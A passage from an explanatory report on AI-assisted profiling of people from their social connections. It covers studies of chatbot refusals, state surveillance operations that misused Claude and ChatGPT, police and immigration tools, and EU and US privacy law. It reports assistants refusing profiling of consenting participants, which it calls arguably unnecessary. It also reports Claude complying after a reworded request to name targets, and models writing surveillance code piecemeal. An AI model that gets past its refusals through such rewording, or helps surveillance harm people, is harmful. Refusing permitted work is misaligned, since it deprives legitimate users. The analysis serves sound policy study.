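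Those models are old, and more recent ones may behave differently. Hussain (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, tested the free version of ChatGPT between March and May 2026. It gave substantive guidance on 33 (60%) of 55 plainly worded requests connected with surveillance. The requests ranged from camera networks to profiling individuals, and an engineer could have made some of them in the course of ordinary work. Hussain chose them to explore what the assistant might produce, so the 60% rate applies only to this set.

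Other assistants were stricter around the same time. For *Consent-Based LLM-OSINT for Person Profile Compilation* (February 2026), Lin, Pi and colleagues asked Claude and ChatGPT's Deep Research mode to profile people who had agreed to take part. The assistants often refused, but the paper gives no counts. The team also built its own system from Alibaba's Qwen models and compared it with a human analyst on ten people.

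| | Claims that were correct | Known facts found | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custom system | 81% | 73% | 1.5 hours |
| Human analyst | 95% | 93% | 4.2 hours |

Lin and colleagues conclude that a task may still be feasible when a consumer product refuses it. Because they excluded sensitive inferences, their comparison shows that such a system can compile public facts, but not that it can estimate someone's religion from their friends.

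The refusals still made profiling harder. Without them, anyone could get a profile by typing a name, but the team had to connect search tools, databases and several stages of checking. That would stop many jealous former partners, but probably not a company with a software department. However, the people concerned had consented, so the assistants could reasonably have accepted the requests they turned down.

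A provider could give its model a standing instruction to refuse invasive work. Chen and colleagues added such an instruction to four models and tested each at four stages of profiling. The instruction blocked nothing in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and stage, and about 7% of attempts in the other. This is not very surprising, because a request to summarise one web page gives little sign that the summary will be used in a profile.

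### Accounts, identity checks and open models

If monitoring suggests that someone is using an account for profiling, the provider can warn the user, restrict the account or close it. Hussain mentions that in February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts whose users had worked with ChatGPT on a tool for monitoring human rights protests on social media. This shows that a company can catch some misuse, but nobody outside the company knows how much it misses.

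Companies could also require proof of identity for heavy use. Chen and colleagues' agent processed between 330,000 and 680,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per person with its three strongest models. Profiling 10,000 people would take 3 to 7 billion tokens, which would stand out on most accounts. One profile takes about as much text as a few novels, and many people give a model that much text for harmless reasons. Identity checks would therefore do more against bulk profiling than against someone obsessed with Rosa.

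Volume alone can't show what an account is for, because software companies use billions of tokens too. Identity checks can't show it either, since the warehouse owner can prove who he is and still have no legitimate reason to ask about the union. The main benefit of these checks is that someone who has given a real name has more to lose, and investigators would know whom to question. But the provider also acquires another sensitive record, and a reporter who needs to stay anonymous may lose access.

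None of these measures applies to a model that someone runs on their own computer. Lermen and colleagues note that users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models, which anyone can download, and that nobody monitors what those users do. Lin and colleagues, however, used Qwen models through an online service, which could in principle apply its own rules.

Open models' weaker performance used to offer some protection. In tests, Chen and colleagues' agent found 19 facts per person with a Qwen3 model, and 78% of what it reported was correct. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it found 96 facts per person, and 93% were correct. But that protection shrinks as open models improve, and a company can't withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

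### Searches with a good reason

A complete ban on investigating people would also block useful work. A journalist may want to know whether the owner of a company that won a public contract is the minister's brother. An insurer may suspect that two drivers who claimed to be strangers after a collision are old friends. A family may be looking for a son who stopped answering his phone.

The first two requests are about a particular tie, and a good answer needn't include anyone's religion, health or sexual orientation. A provider could let an agent look for evidence of that tie and have it leave out everything else it finds. This would limit the damage if the stated reason for the request were false, although the agent would still have to read the other material to find what it needs. The answer should also separate what the agent read in a document from what it inferred, because the insurer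 might reject an honest claim if the agent wrongly inferred a friendship.

Providers could offer wider access to newsrooms, fraud investigators and charities that prove who they are and agree to keep records of their searches. That would favour established organisations over a freelance reporter or a volunteer with a good reason to ask. Staff at the approved organisations could also misuse the access.

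Missing people are the hardest case, because some of them don't want to be found. A violent husband may describe the wife who fled him as missing, and the obvious way to trace her is through her friends and relatives. The provider can't tell from the request whether she is missing or hiding from him. If the agent reports only to the police or a charity, that organisation can tell her that someone is looking for her and let her decide whether to reply.

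## Who uses such tools, and what does the law allow?

Police forces and governments are the best-documented users of profiling tools. Officials use some of these systems on real people, while companies are still testing others. In several cases, an AI company caught someone trying to profile people but couldn't see the result. Some uses, such as insurers unmasking their customers, are so far only feared.

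### Deployed systems

The clearest case of a deployed system built on relational data is in Mali. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a consultant who was probably working with the state intelligence service used Claude to build a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. The platform collects call records, text messages and voice calls, infers secret meetings, and uses a language model to write a dossier on any phone number. The dossier component doesn't require a warrant, at the operator's request.

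Claude wrote software for the platform but did not write the dossiers. The platform runs other models on local computers, so it kept working after Anthropic banned the consultant's account. It covers most of a country, whereas the Stanford phone study had only hundreds of volunteers. Anthropic doesn't report how often the inferred meetings took place, and since secret meetings are presumably rare, many of the inferred ones may not have happened.

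Anthropic also banned accounts linked to two Iranian security units. One unit claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in a year. It used Claude to analyse the network behind 155,216 tweets and named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. Claude refused explicit requests to profile people, but it completed many of the programming tasks that the surveillance depended on.

Operators in China used people's connections as leverage as well as evidence. One looked for Uyghurs in Syria who still had family in Xinjiang, because Chinese police could put pressure on those relatives. Another operation compiled dossiers on Catholic, Tibetan Buddhist and Falun Gong figures, with a standard heading for anything officials could exploit. In a third, Claude refused to write a report for the security services, then complied with a reworded request and named ten private citizens as targets for measures such as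 coercive questioning.

Anthropic's investigators could read what these users typed, but they usually couldn't see what officials did with the answers. Nobody outside the company can check its account. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they don't show how common such work is. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says in Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) that AI is making state surveillance cheaper rather than changing whom governments target. One Chinese religious affairs unit that used to employ many teams of analysts now produces thousands of investigations a month from a single office.

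In the United States, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) uses ELITE, an app from the data-analysis company Palantir. 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* describes a map of potential deportation targets, with a dossier on each person and a confidence score for their current address. The *AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), ICE's parent department, lists the AI's purpose as extracting addresses from documents such as warrants and rap sheets. This stated use does not involve inferring facts from people's connections.

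*ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App* (Loftus, 2026) reports that ICE gave new employees access to restricted information in the app before they had passed background checks. The government never published the legally required privacy assessment for the app.

Officials and reporters disagree about whether ICE keeps files on citizens. In February 2026, its acting director told a House committee that no database was tracking US citizens, according to a letter from the Office of Representative Goldman (2026). In October, the journalist Chen (2026) described reports that ICE was using a Palantir database to compile files on people who had protested. A lawyer for the protesters argued that this infringed their First Amendment rights.

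There is less evidence that immigration officials map people's ties. DHS has an AI tool that searches social media and suggests matches for an analyst to review. According to the DHS inventory quoted in Tech Policy Press' *DHS AI Surveillance Arsenal Grows as Agency Defies Courts*, officials don't rely on the output alone. The website subtxtpress, citing a 2025 lawsuit, reports that ICE and the State Department hold licences for a product that maps connections across more than 200 platforms. A licence shows that officials could make such maps, but not how often they do or whether the maps are accurate.

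Data brokers supply some of the data these tools use. Cushing and Masnick describe on their blog Techdirt a leaked list of tools available throughout ICE, which includes location data harvested from smartphones. Brokers have also begun to sell agents along with the records. Thomson Reuters' *Professional-grade AI* advertises a feature of the company's CLEAR records service that "plans and executes investigative steps". The seller's description is evidence that the product is on the market, but not that it works well.

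### Tools on trial

Clearview AI, a face-recognition company that sells to police forces, was testing an agent called InquiryIQ in September 2026. Lacsina's *This AI can search the web and piece together your life* summarises a report on the agent by the magazine WIRED. The agent starts from a face match and searches the web for the person's aliases, employers, addresses, social media accounts and associates. Clearview says that it hasn't released the tool for police use and that a human would have to verify the results. It also argues that automation could leave a clearer record of how investigators found something.

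ICE may be an obvious customer for such tools, since it signed a $9.2 million contract for Clearview's face search in 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported ICE contracts with Clearview AI for facial recognition technology*. A wrong face match would fill a person's profile with somebody else's associates.

Flock Safety, which runs a large network of number-plate cameras, is testing a tool called OS Investigate with a small group of American police agencies. WIRED's reporters reconstructed it from code exposed through Flock's login pages. Constantin (2026) explains in *Flock’s new AI tool lets police search people by movement* that an officer can search for a pattern of movement without a plate, a name or a crime. The tool can then attach relatives, phone numbers and online accounts to a plate. Constantin warns that a link between two vehicles doesn't mean their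 owners know each other. For example, two strangers who drop their children at the same school every morning would produce a very regular pattern.

Flock told WIRED that the tool helps investigators work with information their agencies can already access, and that it may change before release. But at least 50 officers have been charged with or accused of misusing the existing cameras, many of them to stalk women, according to a *Washington Post* investigation cited in *Flock’s New AI Tool Does Much More Than Track License Plates* (Wright, 2026). A tool that also shows a woman's relatives and online accounts would give an officer who is stalking her more places to look.

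A commercial platform for profiling people in Iran and the Persian Gulf reached the pilot stage before Anthropic banned its builder in June 2026. Its operator gave Claude about 25 social media posts at a time and asked for each writer's location, demographic group and political leaning, with a confidence rating. Anthropic found no evidence that the operator had used the system's later stages on real targets.

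### Attempts and fears

OpenAI's *PRC-linked abuse* (2025) describes a user, apparently linked to the Chinese government, who asked ChatGPT to identify the organisers of a petition in Mongolia. The model returned only public information, which didn't include their names. Another user wanted help with a proposal for a system that would compare transport bookings with police records and warn of travel by "high-risk" people connected with Uyghurs. The user didn't ask ChatGPT to build the system, and OpenAI couldn't establish whether anyone had built it.

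An operation may go ahead even if a model refuses to help. In a later case, a user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit reports on a campaign that targeted dissidents and their families. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), the campaign involved hundreds of staff and models running on local computers. ChatGPT refused to help plan one operation, against a Japanese politician, but the operation apparently went ahead anyway. OpenAI found traces of several of these activities online, but much of the account rests on the user's claims.

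Intelligence agencies' use of such tools is harder to establish. Privacy International's *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, concludes that the agencies' AI tools can "likely" map relationships and identify targets. The campaign group based this on leaks, procurement notices and public statements. This evidence makes relationship mapping probable, particularly as agencies did it long before language models existed, but it doesn't document a particular system.

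There is even less evidence about insurers and background-check companies. Daniel Paleka, one of the researchers behind the dossier study, says in CyberScoop's *LLMs are getting better at unmasking people online* that such firms would probably be interested in identifying anonymous accounts. This is a reasonable guess about their incentives, but it isn't evidence that they do so.

### A partner's name in European law

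The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives special protection to data that reveal ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or union membership, and to data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. An organisation may not process such data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. The regulation doesn't specify whether these rules cover facts that only imply such a trait.

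In August 2022, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in case C-184/20 that data from which someone can deduce a person's sexual orientation, by comparing facts, are as sensitive as an explicit statement of it. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required the director of a publicly funded environmental organisation to declare his private interests. He didn't file a declaration, and the dispute reached the Court. The state ethics commission would have published much of the declaration online, including the name of his spouse or partner, and a couple's names usually show whether they are of the same sex.

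In that case, a single tie made the answer almost certain. Most inferences from friends are much weaker, but two later rulings suggest that the prohibition may cover them too. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court said that the prohibition applies even if the information revealed is wrong and the company is not looking for sensitive information. In 2024 it held that orders for medicines from an online pharmacy are health data about the customer, even if the medicines are only probably for that customer.

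The Court hasn't said how probable an inference must be for the data to count as sensitive. If anything above the base rate were enough, almost every friend list would be sensitive data, because almost every list shifts some estimate slightly. That would be unworkable for any company that stores contacts. Requiring near-certainty would exempt most of the profiling that the rule seems intended to prevent. For example, a company could label Nora a church member on a 65% estimate. A sensible test would be whether the organisation records or acts on the inference, but the 2023 ruling makes it risky for a company to rely on that.

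An exception covers data that people have "manifestly" made public themselves. It wouldn't cover a post by Ines about Rosa's union membership, since Rosa didn't publish it. In another 2024 ruling, the Court held that a man's mention of his homosexuality at a public event did not allow Meta to process other data about his sexual orientation.

A draft of the European Commission's "digital omnibus", a package of changes to digital law, leaked in November 2025. It would have limited the special category to data that directly reveal a trait, which would have reversed much of C-184/20. The Commission dropped that change from the proposal it published later that month, though the proposal would let developers process some sensitive data when building and running AI systems, subject to safeguards. The European Parliament and the member states still had to agree to the package.

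The published proposal also revises the definition of personal data. Information would not be personal for an organisation that has no means it is reasonably likely to use to identify someone. Under the existing GDPR, regulators already have to consider the cost and time that identification would take. Agents can identify some anonymous writers for a few dollars, so more records should count as personal under either version.

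### What the AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act, whose first prohibitions took effect in February 2025, bans systems that sort individuals by their biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation. The Act defines biometric data as the product of technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as a face image or a fingerprint. The ban therefore does not cover inferences from a friend list, which records whom someone knows and does not measure their body or behaviour.

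A system that infers Rosa's politics from the shape of her face would therefore fall under the ban, while an agent that infers them from the accounts she follows would not, even if it were much more accurate. The ban's list of attributes doesn't include health. The GDPR still applies to the agent, so falling outside the ban doesn't make it lawful.

Other parts of the Act can cover inferences from a person's connections. It bans using a profile of someone as the sole basis for predicting that they will commit a crime, so police could not lawfully make such a prediction from a man's friends alone. It also treats various uses in policing, recruitment and migration as high-risk, which means they are allowed but carry duties such as documentation and human oversight. But the Act exempts systems used exclusively for national security. Privacy International complains of a similar exemption in the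 United Kingdom (which is outside the EU), where the government excludes intelligence agencies from many of its own rules on AI.

### Membership lists in the United States

American constitutional law has protected membership lists, a kind of relational data, since 1958. Alabama was trying to expel the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), a civil rights organisation, and a state court ordered the group to hand over its members' names and addresses. The NAACP supplied other records but withheld the list, and the court fined it $100,000. In *NAACP v. Alabama*, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the organisation. Members whose names had come out earlier had lost jobs and faced threats of violence, and the justices reasoned that people can't associate freely if joining exposes them to such reprisals.

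The ruling limits what a government can force a group to disclose. It doesn't stop the warehouse owner from compiling a list of union members, and it doesn't clearly stop officials from inferring one from public posts. An agency with a good enough agent could get most of what Alabama wanted without asking the NAACP for anything. An inferred list could frighten members as much as the real one and would also include people who had never joined.

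Other limits on government files are weaker than they sound. The Privacy Act of 1974 forbids federal agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, except for authorised law enforcement activity. Any case about dossiers on protesters would probably depend on whether that exception applied. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to the Army's monitoring of political activity because the plaintiffs had shown no harm more specific than being discouraged from such activity.

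### Public information and inferences

Most of the relevant American rules for companies come from the states. About 20 states have general privacy laws, which typically exempt publicly available information. California's exemption includes facts from government records and facts that people have made public themselves. It also includes information that a person told someone who then passed it on, unless the person restricted the information to a specific audience. If Rosa tells Ines over lunch that she belongs to the union, and Ines posts it, a company could argue that Rosa's membership is now publicly available information. European law would treat the same post differently.

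California is stricter about what a company concludes from such facts. Its law counts inferences as personal information if a company uses them to build a profile. In a 2022 advisory opinion, the state's attorney general said that companies must disclose these inferences to people who ask for their data, even if the facts behind them came from public sources. The ordinary right to deletion is narrower. It covers only what a company collected from the person, so it doesn't cover an inference such as Rosa's estimated politics.

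Other states regulate some inferences directly. Colorado generally requires consent before a company infers a sensitive trait from personal data. Washington's health privacy law covers health information that a company derives from other data, such as shopping records.

California also closed part of the deletion gap for data brokers, which it defines as businesses that sell data about people with whom they have no direct relationship. Since January 2026, residents have been able to send one deletion request to every registered broker through a state website. Since August 2026, brokers have had to collect new requests at least every 45 days. They must also delete inferences they have drawn from data they got elsewhere.

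Even so, a request from Omar wouldn't remove his number from his friends' phones, or apply to public records or an agent that runs a new web search. The system works on stored profiles, and agents reduce the need to store any. It is still useful against the cheapest form of mass profiling, buying a finished list.

### Buying what the government could not demand

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a week of someone's location records from a phone company. Agencies have argued that buying similar data from a broker is different because nobody is compelled to hand it over. DHS continues to look for such data. A letter from Senator Kaine's office cites a January 2026 request in which DHS asked companies for information about "Big Data & Ad Tech".

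In 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped federal agencies and police from buying data that they would otherwise need a court order to obtain. The Senate didn't pass it. Montana adopted a similar limit for its own officials in 2025. Neither measure would have much effect on an agent that reads open web pages, since officials don't need a warrant to read them.

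### Collecting, inferring and using

The two legal systems intervene at different points.

| Step | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting ties | Needs a legal basis, even for public data | Largely free for public data, with limits on government demands |
| Inferring a sensitive trait | Prohibited without an exception | Usually allowed, with consent or disclosure rules in some states |
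| Using the result | Limits on discrimination and automated decisions | Bans on particular uses, such as in hiring |

A 2008 American law on genetic information treats acquiring family medical history separately from using it. An employer who happens to read in a newspaper about the illness of a worker's mother hasn't broken the rules on acquiring that history, but may not use it to decide whether to promote the worker. The law covers relatives' illnesses because they are evidence about the worker's own future health.

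Rules on use can also protect people from wrong inferences. Jeffrey Heffernan, a police detective in New Jersey, picked up a candidate's campaign sign for his bedridden mother. Colleagues saw him with the candidate's staff, and his superiors demoted him because they mistakenly believed he supported the candidate. In 2016 the Supreme Court ruled that he could sue, because the city's motive mattered even though its belief was false.

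If the warehouse were in the United States, federal labour law would forbid its owner to dismiss Rosa for belonging to a union, and spying on union activity can itself be unlawful. But Heffernan knew why he had been demoted, whereas Rosa might notice only that she no longer got the better shifts. A rule on how inferences are used can be enforced only if someone discovers the use, which is an argument for also regulating the inference itself, or at least for making companies disclose it. The European rule has the same weakness, since the owner could run an agent at home and keep no record.

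The GDPR and California's privacy law largely do not cover private individuals. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, and California's law applies only to businesses that exceed a certain size or trade heavily in data. Someone who profiles a former partner is more likely to break a law against stalking or harassment, and usually only after acting on the results.

### Should public facts be free to combine?

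A broad ban on inferring things from lawfully obtained facts would face the objection that it restricts free expression. Everyone draws such inferences. A voter might conclude from a minister's friends that the minister is corrupt, and a newspaper might print the evidence as part of its ordinary work. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court treated creating and sharing information as speech when it struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale of records of doctors' prescriptions and their use in marketing.

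*Sorrell* doesn't settle the matter, though, because the Vermont law singled out marketing and let others use the same records. Clearview also argued that the First Amendment protected its turning public photographs into faceprints, but in 2021 an Illinois judge let a privacy case against the company go ahead despite that argument. The case settled before any higher court ruled on the argument.

Those who favour limits reply that combining facts on a large scale has effects that the separate facts don't. The US Supreme Court recognised this in 1989, when it protected the "practical obscurity" of public records that are scattered and hard to gather. The European Court of Human Rights reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning in 2017, in a case from Finland, where anyone can look up other people's taxable income. The Finnish authorities had stopped a company from publishing the figures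 for 1.2 million people and selling them by text message. The court upheld the ban, accepting that a public interest in letting people consult a record doesn't imply a public interest in distributing the whole record.

CyberScoop reports that Paleka generally opposes AI systems restricting their users, but makes an exception here because "your freedom stops where the other person's freedom [begins]". This argument applies better to private people than to public officials. A rule could prohibit sensitive inferences about private individuals and leave reporters free to search for a minister's business ties. Such a rule would be much easier to defend than a ban on all profiling, although courts would still have to decide who counts as a private individual. A minister's partner, for example, is a private individual in most respects, but not when the partner's company wins a government contract.

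The Lithuanian case involved this difficulty. The state wanted the names online partly so that the public could help spot conflicts of interest, because the ethics commission couldn't check every declaration. The Court replied that a lack of staff didn't justify publishing the names, and that the website could show the word "partner" instead of a name, together with any relevant interests. This protects the director's private life, and little oversight is lost if the commission does its work. But a reporter who suspects that the commission is overlooking someone would still need the name.
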